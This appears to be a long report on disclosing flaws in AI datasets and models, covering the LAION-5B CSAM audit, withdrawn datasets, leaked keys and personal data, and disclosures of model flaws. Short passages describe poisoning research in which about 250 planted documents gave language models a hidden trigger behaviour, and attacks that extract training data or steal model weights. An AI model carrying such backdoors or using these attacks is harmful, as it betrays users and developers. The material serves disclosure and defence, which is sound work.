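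Thiel first checked the sample that came with the tip and found nothing. He then designed a search to count illegal images without seeing or storing them. He started with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's service for matching perceptual hashes, which accepted five queries a second by default. Checking all 5.85 billion entries at that rate would have taken 37 years, so he began with the entries that scored high on the automatic estimate in LAION's metadata of how likely each image was to be unsafe for work.

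For each of these, he sent Microsoft only the address. Microsoft's service fetched the picture, checked it and returned the result, so the picture never reached a Stanford computer.

Thiel then passed the addresses of the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can lawfully view such images. They discarded false matches, sorted the rest by type of abuse, and marked pictures in which they could not judge the person's age. This made the count more reliable and was also necessary for the next step, in which Thiel used each confirmed picture's embedding to find the entries most similar to it in content. He said that a false match, such as a photo of a toaster, would have spoiled that search.

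The search for neighbours produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which Thiel ran through PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA only recognises images that somebody has already catalogued, so he checked the remaining candidates with a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn that estimates whether a picture is CSAM. He sent the addresses of the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre. Because the classifier has to process the picture itself, this step brought Thiel's team closer to handling the material than any other. They ran the classifier in a temporary cloud environment.

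Finally, NCMEC, the American hotline, gave him access to its cryptographic hashes of known images. These hashes miss resized copies, because changing a single bit of a file changes its hash completely. But LAION's metadata already included hashes of this kind, so he could compare the two lists without downloading any images, and could check even images that had since gone offline.

Each party received only what it needed. Microsoft received image URLs, the Canadian centre viewed the images, and Stanford received the results. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that its researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the matches to NCMEC. However, the method depends on institutional access. Stanford already used PhotoDNA for its social media research and had worked with Thorn before, while a student scanning a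 dataset for a course project usually has no such arrangements.

### Why 3,226 is a floor

The search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. Nobody outside had confirmed the other 2,218, but that does not make them false alarms, since the centre could not always confirm a match.

Both numbers are too low, partly because the search in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on incomplete lists of known images. Thiel also started from LAION's estimate of which pictures were unsafe, so the search could miss an abuse image that LAION's classifier had rated as harmless, unless the image resembled a confirmed one.

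About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so his count of 3,226 left out any abuse images they had led to, though those images may well have been available when earlier users downloaded the dataset. If dead links had led to abuse images as often as live ones, the true count would be about 4,600 (3,226 / 0.7). It would be higher still if abuse images disappear faster than other images, as they probably do. Thiel's own guess, a "gut feeling", was two to five times what he had found, or roughly 6,500 to 16,000.

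### Who heard first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Someone reports a suspicious LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face |
| March 2023 | A LAION engineer removes that entry |
| About September 2023 | Thiel begins his study |
| By 19 December 2023 | Child protection organisations have the addresses, and reporters have the study |
| 19 December 2023 | LAION hears of the study from the press and withdraws its datasets |
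| 20 December 2023 | Stanford publishes |
| February to April 2024 | LAION receives lists of hashes from Thiel and two child protection organisations |
| 30 August 2024 | LAION releases a cleaned version |

LAION, the dataset's maintainer, was the last of the main parties to know. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It called this a breach of normal practice for security flaws. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand and said he did not intend the study as "some kind of gotcha". Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report. Both accounts could be true if a journalist supplied the copy.

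LAION had a good case for some advance notice. It took the official copies down the day it heard, which was the only repair it could make alone. Until then, it kept offering new users a list that Stanford knew contained links to abuse images. Depending on when the first matches came back, Stanford might have been able to give LAION two or three months' notice without delaying publication.

In Stanford's favour, it first told organisations that could get websites to delete the pictures, which would protect later users of every copy of the dataset, not only LAION's. Those removals were still in progress when Stanford published. Earlier private reports had also achieved little, but they concerned single entries with suspicious captions. A list of matches confirmed by a national child protection charity would have been much harder to dismiss. It is hard to see what harm a few days' notice to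 LAION would have done.

### Cleaning the list without publishing a map

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M together and called the withdrawal temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of any CSAM. It was left to users to act on the copies they already had, and other people were offering some copies for download.

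Thiel at first planned to find the illegal entries and get them out of the dataset. He gave up because maintainers store such datasets with a full history of changes, so anyone could find the deleted addresses by comparing the versions before and after a clean-up. By December he thought the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched."

LAION avoided this problem with help from Thiel, the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. In early 2023 it had computed exact fingerprints, or hashes, of its images to stop anyone from swapping in false pictures later. It compared these with the hashes its partners supplied, so it never had to open a link.

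| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches overlap, and LAION counted 2,236 distinct links. It deleted them along with about 65 million other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious, so that each of the 2,236 is hidden among some 29,000 others. It also removed links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had sent. LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, a little over eight months after the withdrawal. A second version also leaves out most adult sexual content.

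LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. But it is an upper bound only on working links to images that the two organisations knew of in July 2024. Many of the links had probably died by then, as LAION says, but anyone who downloaded the images in 2022 may still have them.

LAION also matched files by exact hash, which misses copies that have been changed even slightly. Of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied, 1,400 matched nothing in LAION's list, and LAION doesn't explain why. The wider deletion may have removed many of those images, but 2,236 is still closer to a minimum than a maximum for the number of illegal images early users received.

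Thiel believed that LAION could have done this matching at the start. A child protection organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the dataset, but LAION did not consult one and relied on keywords and CLIP instead. It now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web get hash lists from such organisations.

Researchers have used the new version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a set of 19 million images drawn from it. But removing material from one list does not remove it from others made from the same web archive. Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool's makers acknowledge a substantial overlap with LAION-5B.

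### The models stayed available for longer

LAION-5B was best known for its use in training Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset, but nine days after his report came out, he knew of no model withdrawn because of it. Probably thousands of models had been built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

Companies disagreed about who was responsible. Stability AI, the firm most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, replied that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, and that Stability AI's own models used a filtered part of the data. Thiel wanted platforms to stop offering models that were based on version 1.5 and lacked safeguards. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre pointed out that many people already had the model on their own machines and that it could not be taken back.

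In August 2024, Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, one day before the cleaned dataset appeared. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris had recently asked the company why the model was still public. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, so the public record doesn't establish that Thiel's report caused the removal.

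The effect of the illegal images on the models is also uncertain. Thiel acknowledged in his report that a model can produce such material without having seen real abuse images, by combining what it has learned about sexual activity and about children. He thought the real images probably had some further influence, particularly where repeated copies of the same picture could reinforce the likeness of one victim. If he is right that a model can produce this material without real abuse images, removing 2,236 links does not by itself make a future model safe, and the choice of other training data also matters.

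### NudeNet and the suspended account

The NudeNet case began with Mark Russo, a developer who wanted the dataset to test his app, which was being built to detect nudity in pictures on the user's own device. Google checks its users' accounts for CSAM with automated tools and specialist staff. On 31 July 2025 it suspended Russo's accounts, and he lost his email of 14 years and the services that ran his apps and the advertising in them.

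He appealed the same day and explained that the pictures came from a research dataset he had believed contained only adults. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also wrote to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, which investigated.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection published its own findings in October 2025. More than 120 of the nearly 680 images showed victims whom the centre or others had already identified, including some Canadians and Americans. Its staff combined image matching with manual review but did not search for abuse images unknown to the centre, so the total is also a minimum. That total is about one image in 1,000, a far higher proportion than Thiel found in LAION-5B.

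404 Media based its report of the account suspension on Russo's story and a statement from Google. The company confirmed that it had detected CSAM in his account and conceded that its reviewers should have recognised the upload as non-malicious. It restored the account after the reporter asked for comment. The headline, *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data. Google Banned Him For It*, is slightly misleading, because Google's scan found the images and Google suspended him for having them, before he reported anything.

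### What made maintainers and hosts act

| Dataset and year of audit | Who looked at the pictures | What led to its withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images, 2020 | The auditors | Press coverage of a draft paper |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | The auditors, who blurred what they published | LAION withdrew it two years later, together with LAION-5B |
| LAION-5B, 2023 | The Canadian centre, on Stanford's behalf | News of the study, one day before publication |
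| NudeNet, 2025 | The Canadian centre | A removal notice from the centre |

In all four cases, outsiders could investigate the datasets without the maintainer's permission because the data was public. The two child abuse investigations also withheld the images' addresses from the public and reported the addresses to organisations that could act on them. This is stricter than a software embargo, because nobody plans to publish the addresses later.

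The cases differ most in what prompted a response. Two of the datasets had been freely available for years before press attention brought them down within weeks or hours. That fits the evidence from software that vendors move faster when they face publicity. NudeNet is the exception and came closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure. A finder told a coordinator, which checked the claim and notified the host, Academic Torrents, and the host acted before the coordinator published. Academic Torrents had reason to take the notice seriously because its sender could examine the pictures and state that they were illegal. Birhane and her co-authors had no comparable authority when they wrote that LAION-400M contained illegal material.

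Thiel, who had an institution and established partners, fared much better than Russo, who had neither and lost access to his livelihood for months. Companies such as Google and Microsoft controlled the tools that might have warned Russo about the files before he uploaded them.

Thiel worried that readers would blame open datasets, when openness was the only reason he could study this one. He suspected that closed training sets had the same problem to varying degrees. He had already noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that developers have since become so cautious about disclosing training data that it is hard to tell how much current image generators rely on LAION's datasets.

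## How can users be warned about a flawed dataset that has already been copied?

When software vendors fix a bug, they can usually reach the people who run their programs. Phones and browsers check for updates and install them, often without asking the user. Datasets have no such channel. A researcher downloads the files once, puts them on a university server and may never return to the official page. If the maintainer later deletes a thousand bad entries, the copy on the server still has them.

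The copies also change form. Some people post the complete files on another site, known as a mirror. Others keep a subset, crop the pictures or add their own labels, and publish the result under a new name. Still others train a model on the data and share the model without the data. The maintainer seldom hears about any of this, and someone who uses a cropped version may not know where the pictures came from.

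### Two face datasets that stayed in use

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) describes two popular datasets that their makers took offline in April 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M was supposed to hold pictures of celebrities, but it included private people who had not consented. DukeMTMC, made for tracking people across several cameras, had broken Duke University's rules for research on human subjects. Neither official page gave a reason or told users to stop using the data, though Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over".

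Two years later Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced how both datasets had been used. They collected the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it, read about a fifth of them, and recorded which had used the data. Including a third dataset that had not been withdrawn, the study covered 946 papers.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
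| Papers that cited it or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers read | 276 | 275 |
| Papers read that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Sites that still offered the original | 2 | None found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories that still offered models trained on it | 20 | None found |

Extrapolating the 2020 figures to all the citing papers gives roughly 275 and 370 uses in the first full year after withdrawal. The study therefore shows that hundreds of papers passed peer review using data that its creators had taken down. It can't measure how much the withdrawals reduced use, because some of that work must have been under way before April 2019 and nobody knows how many uses there would have been if both datasets had stayed online.

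The Duke case is more instructive because the original dataset seems to have been removed successfully, yet its most popular derivative, a set of cropped images of people for recognising the same person in different footage, was still free to download. Peng and his co-authors could not find the original anywhere. Of 135 papers that used the data, at least 116 had used a derived dataset, according to a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre.

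When Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, it also removed a safeguard, because the page it took down contained the licence that prohibited redistribution. Somebody uploaded the full dataset to Academic Torrents less than two months later. Peng and colleagues found that only three of 21 code repositories with models trained on the dataset kept the original restriction to non-commercial research.

### Newer counts

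No one seems to have repeated the Princeton study on that scale, but several recent cases are consistent with its findings. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites about autism, labelled half of them as autistic, and uploaded them to Kaggle, a Google site where people share datasets. Kaggle had removed the collection by May 2022 for breaking its terms. He then put the files on Google Drive and posted the link in Kaggle's comments, and two other users uploaded what appeared to be copies. At least 90 publications cite some version of the dataset, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. Dominy (2026) dates that count to December 2025 in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*.

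The 90 include papers from before the removal, so they don't measure use after it. The copies are better evidence, because they stayed on Kaggle until a journalist asked Google about them, more than three years after Kaggle removed the same pictures from another account.

Criticism of a dataset can even be mistaken for a recommendation. Alexander Gibson and Adrian Barnett, of Queensland University of Technology, found 124 papers that had built medical prediction models on two Kaggle datasets of doubtful origin, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes how one author responded to their concerns by listing 25 other articles that had used the same data. A few months later, researchers justified using the stroke dataset in another preprint by saying that more than 100 articles had used it,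 a number they took from Gibson and Barnett's warning.

Corrections to individual documents can also fail to reach a dataset. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a legal training dataset for passages that the European Union had officially corrected. Of the 2,082 errors he could test for, 1,989 (95.5%) were still there in their original form. That figure deserves some caution because an AI model did the readings and Gracia had to change his search rule after it failed a first check. But he also looked through 337,204 of the dataset's documents and found no correction notices. The dataset's makers had collected the laws as first published, and the corrections were in separate documents.

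### The harm sum without a fix

In the earlier harm formula, *a* was the harm per day while a flaw is secret and *b* the harm per day once the details are public. Without a day *F* on which a fix stops the count, the comparison needs some fixed period instead, say *H* days. If the finder publishes on day *T*, then

total harm = *a* · *T* + *b* · (*H* − *T*)

Each extra day of silence lowers the total by *b* − *a*. If publication makes things worse at all, the total is therefore lowest when the flaw stays unpublished for the whole period. A software embargo ends when a patch arrives, but for a dataset that has already been copied, this reasoning never gives a date for publication.

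What can change the result is action by the people who hold copies. Let *r* be the share of the daily harm that disappears because they delete the bad entries or stop using the data. The second term then becomes (1 − *r*) · *b* · (*H* − *T*), and publishing beats permanent silence only if

*r* > 1 − *a*/*b*

With the earlier rates of *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, copy-holders would have to eliminate more than 90% of the harm, and nothing in the history of MS-Celeb-1M suggests they would. If the finder instead issues a warning that reveals almost nothing, so that *b* is only 1.25, they would have to eliminate more than 20%. For a dataset, then, what the finder publishes matters far more than when she publishes it.

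The condition does not depend on *T* or *H*, so a warning worth issuing should go out as soon as it is ready. A short embargo can still be worthwhile if somebody uses it to lower *b*, for instance by getting websites to delete the pictures that a list of links leads to, or by preparing a clean version for users to switch to. The embargo should end when that work is finished.

The formula treats *r* as if everyone acted on the day of publication, so it overstates the benefit of publication. It also combines very different kinds of harm, and the four cases below differ greatly in how much a stranger gains from the details.

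### Personal data in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a widely downloaded dataset, and found passport numbers and CVs in it. The host, Hugging Face, counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024.

The audit's main findings are categories and estimates. For example, the tool meant to blur faces missed at least 100 million real ones. Publishing an estimate like this warns users about the whole dataset without helping strangers find any particular person.

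CommonPool's makers ran software to locate faces and published the position of every face it found so that the download script could blur them. As Hong and colleagues point out, anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces, and a user can turn the blurring off with a setting.

The people in the pictures have the best claim to a warning, but whoever finds the flaw would have to identify them before writing to them. That would take enormous work for 136,000 CVs, and for 100 million faces it would mean running face recognition on strangers. LAION had provided a search tool so that people could find their own pictures in LAION-5B, but Hong and her co-authors note that it was equally useful to anyone gathering information about somebody else.

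### Passwords and keys in Common Crawl

A leaked password is different because its owner can change it, which makes every copy of the old one harmless. There is again a day *F* because the fix happens outside the dataset.

In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) describes how his company, Truffle Security, scanned the 2.67 billion web pages in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. The scanner looked for strings that resembled passwords or access keys and tried each against the service it belonged to. It found 11,908 that still worked, spread across 2.76 million pages. Nearly 1,500 were for the email marketing service Mailchimp, and an attacker could have used them to send fraudulent messages in a company's name.

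Truffle Security normally helps affected organisations replace their keys. This time it would have had to write to about 12,000 website owners. Leon thought most of them would not know what a key was or how their site worked, and he expected spam filters to catch the messages. The company instead contacted the services that had issued the most keys, and together they cancelled or replaced several thousand. Leon published the totals, the types of key and the method.

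This was a sensible way to deal with unreachable users, and it probably protected far more people than 12,000 emails would have. But "several thousand" revoked keys out of 11,908 suggests that thousands were still live when Leon published. Truffle Security's scanner is open source and the archive is public, so anyone with about 20 rented servers could have rebuilt the list. Leon's reason for not asking Common Crawl to remove the keys was that its purpose is to preserve the public web as it is. Removing them would also have helped less than revoking them, because the keys were still on the live websites.

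### Planted text

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated another weakness of lists of web addresses. The content behind an address can change after the maintainer has checked it, so an outsider can, without altering the list, plant material that later users will download. They told the maintainers of the affected datasets before publishing and suggested simple defences, such as publishing a hash of each file so that a user's computer can reject any file that has changed. This study led LAION to compute the hashes it later used to clean LAION-5B.

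Hashes don't help if the planted text was there when the maintainer computed them. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden behaviour, which in their experiments was producing gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number needed was about the same for models of very different sizes, although the larger ones were trained on far more ordinary text.

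If that result holds for more harmful behaviour, partial cleaning may achieve nothing. If someone planted 1,200 documents and a user deleted three quarters of them, the remaining 300 would still be enough. A complete list of the documents would therefore be very useful to the people cleaning up. But the documents contain the trigger phrase, so publishing them would tell everyone how to set off any model that had already learned from them. A finder would do better to give the list to dataset maintainers and model developers first, and publish it once they have checked their models.

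### Leaked test questions

Leaked test questions put nobody in danger, so whoever finds them can usually publish everything at once. Luccioni and her co-authors cite an audit of C4, a large collection of web text, which found that up to 14.4% of the examples in some language tests appeared word for word in the training data. In CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small image collections that students and researchers have used for years, up to 10% of the test pictures had near-copies among the training pictures. The people who found these duplicates replaced them with new pictures and released a corrected version called ciFAIR, but researchers kept using the original.

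So the correction did not reach many of the people who needed it, even with a full list, a free replacement and no reason for secrecy. CIFAR has a second, similar problem. Its pictures come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its makers withdrew in 2020, but Luccioni and colleagues found both CIFAR datasets still in active use afterwards.

A finder should not post the text of the leaked questions on a web page, because the next crawl will collect it and the questions will leak again. She can list them by number instead.

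### How to publish a removal list

Choosing how to warn users is harder when a dataset contains illegal images or personal data, because a precise list of the bad entries would help conscientious users clean their copies but would also help others find the material. The options differ in who can use them.

| Option | What someone with a copy can do | What a stranger can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of addresses | Delete exactly the bad entries | Where every bad entry is |
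| Public list of hashes | Delete exactly the bad entries | The same, if he has the dataset |
| Hashes for vetted parties only | Clean the copy, if vetted | Nothing, unless the list leaks |
| Cleaned new version | Delete everything the new version lacks, including some good entries | A large group of entries that contains the bad ones |
| Full withdrawal | Delete the whole dataset | That something in it was bad |

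A public list of hashes can reveal the entries it is meant to hide. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, but anyone who has the dataset can hash every entry and see which ones match. For a dataset like LAION-5B, whose entries are web addresses, publishing the hashed addresses would have been almost as revealing as publishing the addresses themselves. Hashing doesn't protect short data either. A nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values, which an ordinary computer can hash in minutes.

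Child protection organisations therefore have good reason to give their hashes only to parties they have vetted, which is how LAION got its lists. But vetting takes time and staff, and few of the people who made the 2.2 million downloads would go through it. LAION has suggested a larger joint effort to make such lists available to researchers who build datasets.

For everyone else, LAION's solution was the cleaned version. Someone with an old copy of LAION-5B, or of a dataset derived from it, can compare that copy with the new list and delete any entries missing from the list. They can do this without learning which of the roughly 65 million deleted entries were illegal and without downloading the whole dataset again.

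Deleting other entries along with the illegal ones hides the illegal ones only if the two resemble each other. LAION chose entries that its filters had marked as suspicious, about 1.1% of the dataset. If it had picked 65 million at random, someone could have run similar filters over the deleted entries and discarded the innocent-looking ones. About 730,000 would have remained, or some 330 for each illegal link instead of 29,000. Even LAION's method narrows the search to that 1.1% of the dataset. Its announcement also gave the range of filter scores that contained nearly all the matches, which LAION could have left out because users don't need it to run the comparison.

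Full withdrawal reveals the least, and it is probably the best option for a small dataset that is easy to replace. It causes more disruption when more people depend on the data, and those people are the most likely to keep an old copy if nobody offers them a clean one. Withdrawal also makes the dataset harder to study. Peng and his co-authors cite the objection that researchers need to be able to examine a dataset if systems in everyday use were trained on it.

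### What a withdrawal notice should contain

Luccioni and her co-authors compared six datasets that their makers had wholly or partly withdrawn. Three had some public notice, while the other three disappeared from their websites without one. Only the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete it.

They propose that whoever withdraws a dataset should publish a report with six parts:

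- the reasons, including who is at risk;
- a plan for cutting off access, telling users and dealing with derived datasets;
- a way to appeal;
- a timetable;
- rules for who may still see the data, for example to audit models trained on it;
- a check by conferences, which would ask authors to confirm that they have not used withdrawn data.

The report would replace the dataset at a permanent identifier, such as the DOI that journals assign to articles. The identifier stays the same when its record changes, so a reader who follows an old citation finds the report and can see which version it concerns. At the time, only about 3% of computer vision datasets had such an identifier. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) illustrates why versions matter with a dataset that had circulated for years in several forms with different measurements before anyone noticed. It also shows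 that a useful notice can be short, as when the catalogue Papers with Code added a line to its Tiny Images page saying that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used".

Luccioni and her co-authors illustrate the plan with a hypothetical dataset of six million faces. The lab emails everyone who has downloaded it, asks another site to remove its copy and post a notice, and takes its own copy down 30 days after the announcement. It considers appeals within 15 days and keeps a sealed copy for auditors.

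The proposal's 30-day warning and sealed copy suit a dataset withdrawn over consent or poor science, but would be badly wrong for illegal images. The warning gives people time to download the dataset before it is removed, and a lab generally can't lawfully keep a sealed copy of CSAM. The proposal does allow faster action where harm is continuing, and a less specific explanation where details would cause more harm or expose the maintainer to lawsuits.

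The lab can send the emails only if it has kept a list of its users. Most maintainers have no such list, because anonymous downloads are convenient for everybody. LAION now asks people for their affiliation before they can download the cleaned dataset, which deters some users but lets LAION know who its users are if it has to issue another warning.

Luccioni and her co-authors also want a central register of withdrawn datasets, run by a large conference or professional society, where outsiders could report problems too. Science already has something like this for retracted papers, but it evidently doesn't help authors who never consult it. Gracia looked up a random sample of retracted papers in OpenAlex, a public index of research. OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 it contained as retracted. Even so, 53% of them had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, though some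 of those citations may be critical.

A warning on the item itself may work better. Gracia gave five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version carried its date and the correction had a label, they chose it 93% of the time. He put the labels in the question, where they were hard to miss, and did not test whether labels in training data would have a similar effect. Still, a field in each record that links to its correction would be copied along with the data, unlike a notice on the maintainer's website.

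### What hosts do with a complaint

Kaggle's recent conduct shows how far practice is from these proposals. Barnett told the site that a folder of supposed stroke patients was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it up. The folder included photographs of film stars and of people with Bell's palsy, a different condition. Barnett then traced four of the pictures to a Canadian dental journal and alerted it, and the journal complained that Kaggle was hosting its images without permission. Kaggle had removed the dataset by July 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports.

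Kaggle's position is that it removes datasets that break its rules, and that bad science doesn't break them. When Gibson reported the stroke and diabetes tables, a representative replied that it was "unclear what response you are looking for". Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to describe where their data came from. A host with a huge number of uploads can't verify each one, and people have legitimate uses for invented data, such as practising methods. But Kaggle could put a warning on a disputed page without deciding who is right. For now, people who find flaws learn to complain about whatever the host's rules cover, and Barnett said he would use copyright again.

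When Kaggle takes down a dataset's page, it tells the uploader why and how to appeal. Everyone else gets an error page with no explanation, and the company did not answer when Retraction Watch asked how users find out. This lack of explanation has already complicated one correction. When *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper that had used the stroke pictures, the journal wrote in its retraction notice that nobody could verify the data "through its original source" any more.

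So far, publishers have done more than hosts to reach people who hold copies. After two suspicious papers led Springer Nature to the dataset of children's photographs, it searched its journals and books for other uses, decided to retract 38 publications, and alerted other publishers. The Transmitter found 25 more papers in journals from the engineering society IEEE, which said it was investigating. In 2023, Wiley retracted two papers that used the same photographs, but for unrelated reasons, and it learned of the concerns about the dataset only recently. These publishers would not reach a company that trains a product on the photographs and publishes nothing.

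## When should a flaw in a model be made public?

When to publish a flaw in a model depends mostly on who can still repair the copies in use. Some models are easier to repair than datasets. A cleaned dataset protects only the people who download it again, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it once for every user, including those who never heard of the flaw.

### Hosted models, shared flaws and open weights

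Fixing a flaw in a hosted model ends the harm more completely than patching ordinary software, where many machines stay unpatched for months. The embargo can therefore be short, and the finder has less reason to wait once the developer has fixed the flaw thoroughly. But the fix may not be thorough, because a developer can block one phrasing in an afternoon, while removing the underlying tendency may take a new round of training. If the finder publishes the method too soon, readers can look for variants the developer missed.

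A flaw that affects several companies' hosted models is also easier to handle than one shared by several vendors' software. In the earlier example, three vendors had fixes ready on days 30, 60 and 120, and the lowest possible total harm was 360, because every patch had to be held until day 120 so that the first would not reveal the flaw. Outsiders can't inspect the code on a company's servers, so each company can repair its model as soon as its fix is ready, and only publication has to wait for the slowest. The total harm is then 30 + 60 + 120 = 210. This is slightly optimistic, since someone probing the models may notice a new refusal and guess the reason. It also depends on the finder having told all three companies, since they don't pass such reports to each other by default.

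A flaw that hosted and open-weight models share is the most awkward case, because nobody can repair the copies of the open model that people already have. Once every hosted model is fixed, publication is safe for the companies that run them, but the open model is still as exploitable as before.

### Three disclosures, 2023 to 2025

On 11 July 2023, researchers including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that Project Zero had made customary. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they had studied.

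By early December, ChatGPT was answering the researchers' request with a warning that the request might break OpenAI's rules. The researchers had stressed that blocking one method of extracting memorised text leaves the text inside the model. The 90-day embargo gave OpenAI time to deal with the method, but the text was still in the model when the embargo ended.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published by Carlini and another group on 11 March 2024, showed that a paying customer could recover a small part of some companies' secret model weights. Before publishing, the researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting weights from its models, confirmed the results with the company, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.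 At OpenAI's request, the researchers left out the size of a component in a model the company was still selling.

Several of these researchers worked at Google, which gave them better access to rival companies' security staff than most people who find flaws have. Even so, Carlini did not think the field had settled rules. At a workshop in October 2024, he contrasted AI with his earlier work testing company networks, where everyone knew whom to tell and when. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) recounts his example of a flaw in a model that other businesses use through a programming interface. The flaw affects those businesses too, and he was unsure whether the finder should tell them.

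A disclosure in 2025 went much faster. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of the report, and it described the case publicly in September. The centre had worked with OpenAI before and already knew the system, so this is probably close to the fastest such a process can go. Still, it suggests that 60 or 90 days should be an upper limit for a hosted product, and that many repairs need far less time.

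### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning

All three disclosures followed the pattern of software security. Before any of them happened, people disagreed about whether AI researchers should follow it at all. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. The company called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that secrecy was futile. One of them also cited security practice, objecting that software embargoes often last only about a month.

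Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides relied on an analogy that might not hold. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders only if a good defence exists and they can spread it without too much expense or effort. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically.

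Publishing flaws works badly for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks one by one all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the locks, because it exploits the way people deal with each other. They cited criminals who had used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising colleagues by their voices, which is useful and hard to give up. Software that detects fake speech might help, but somebody would have to run it on everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade a detector they have access to.

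One argument is that publishing a method mainly helps people with intermediate skills, because experts could have found it themselves and the least skilled can't use it. Who benefits also depends on what the researcher releases. Code helps people who couldn't write it, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model.

Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If five groups each reason this way, all five publish, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. They told researchers to ask themselves which decision they would want the whole field to make.

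Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. But at the 2024 workshop Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, argued that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was closer to Shevlane and Dafoe. She pointed out that AI systems behave probabilistically, which makes it hard to establish why a harm occurs and therefore hard to prevent it.

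Later events support parts of the argument. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. The telephone fraud had been in the news for more than four years by then, so a public warning had evidently not been enough to prevent this kind of fraud. But when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and delaying the release may have prevented very little.

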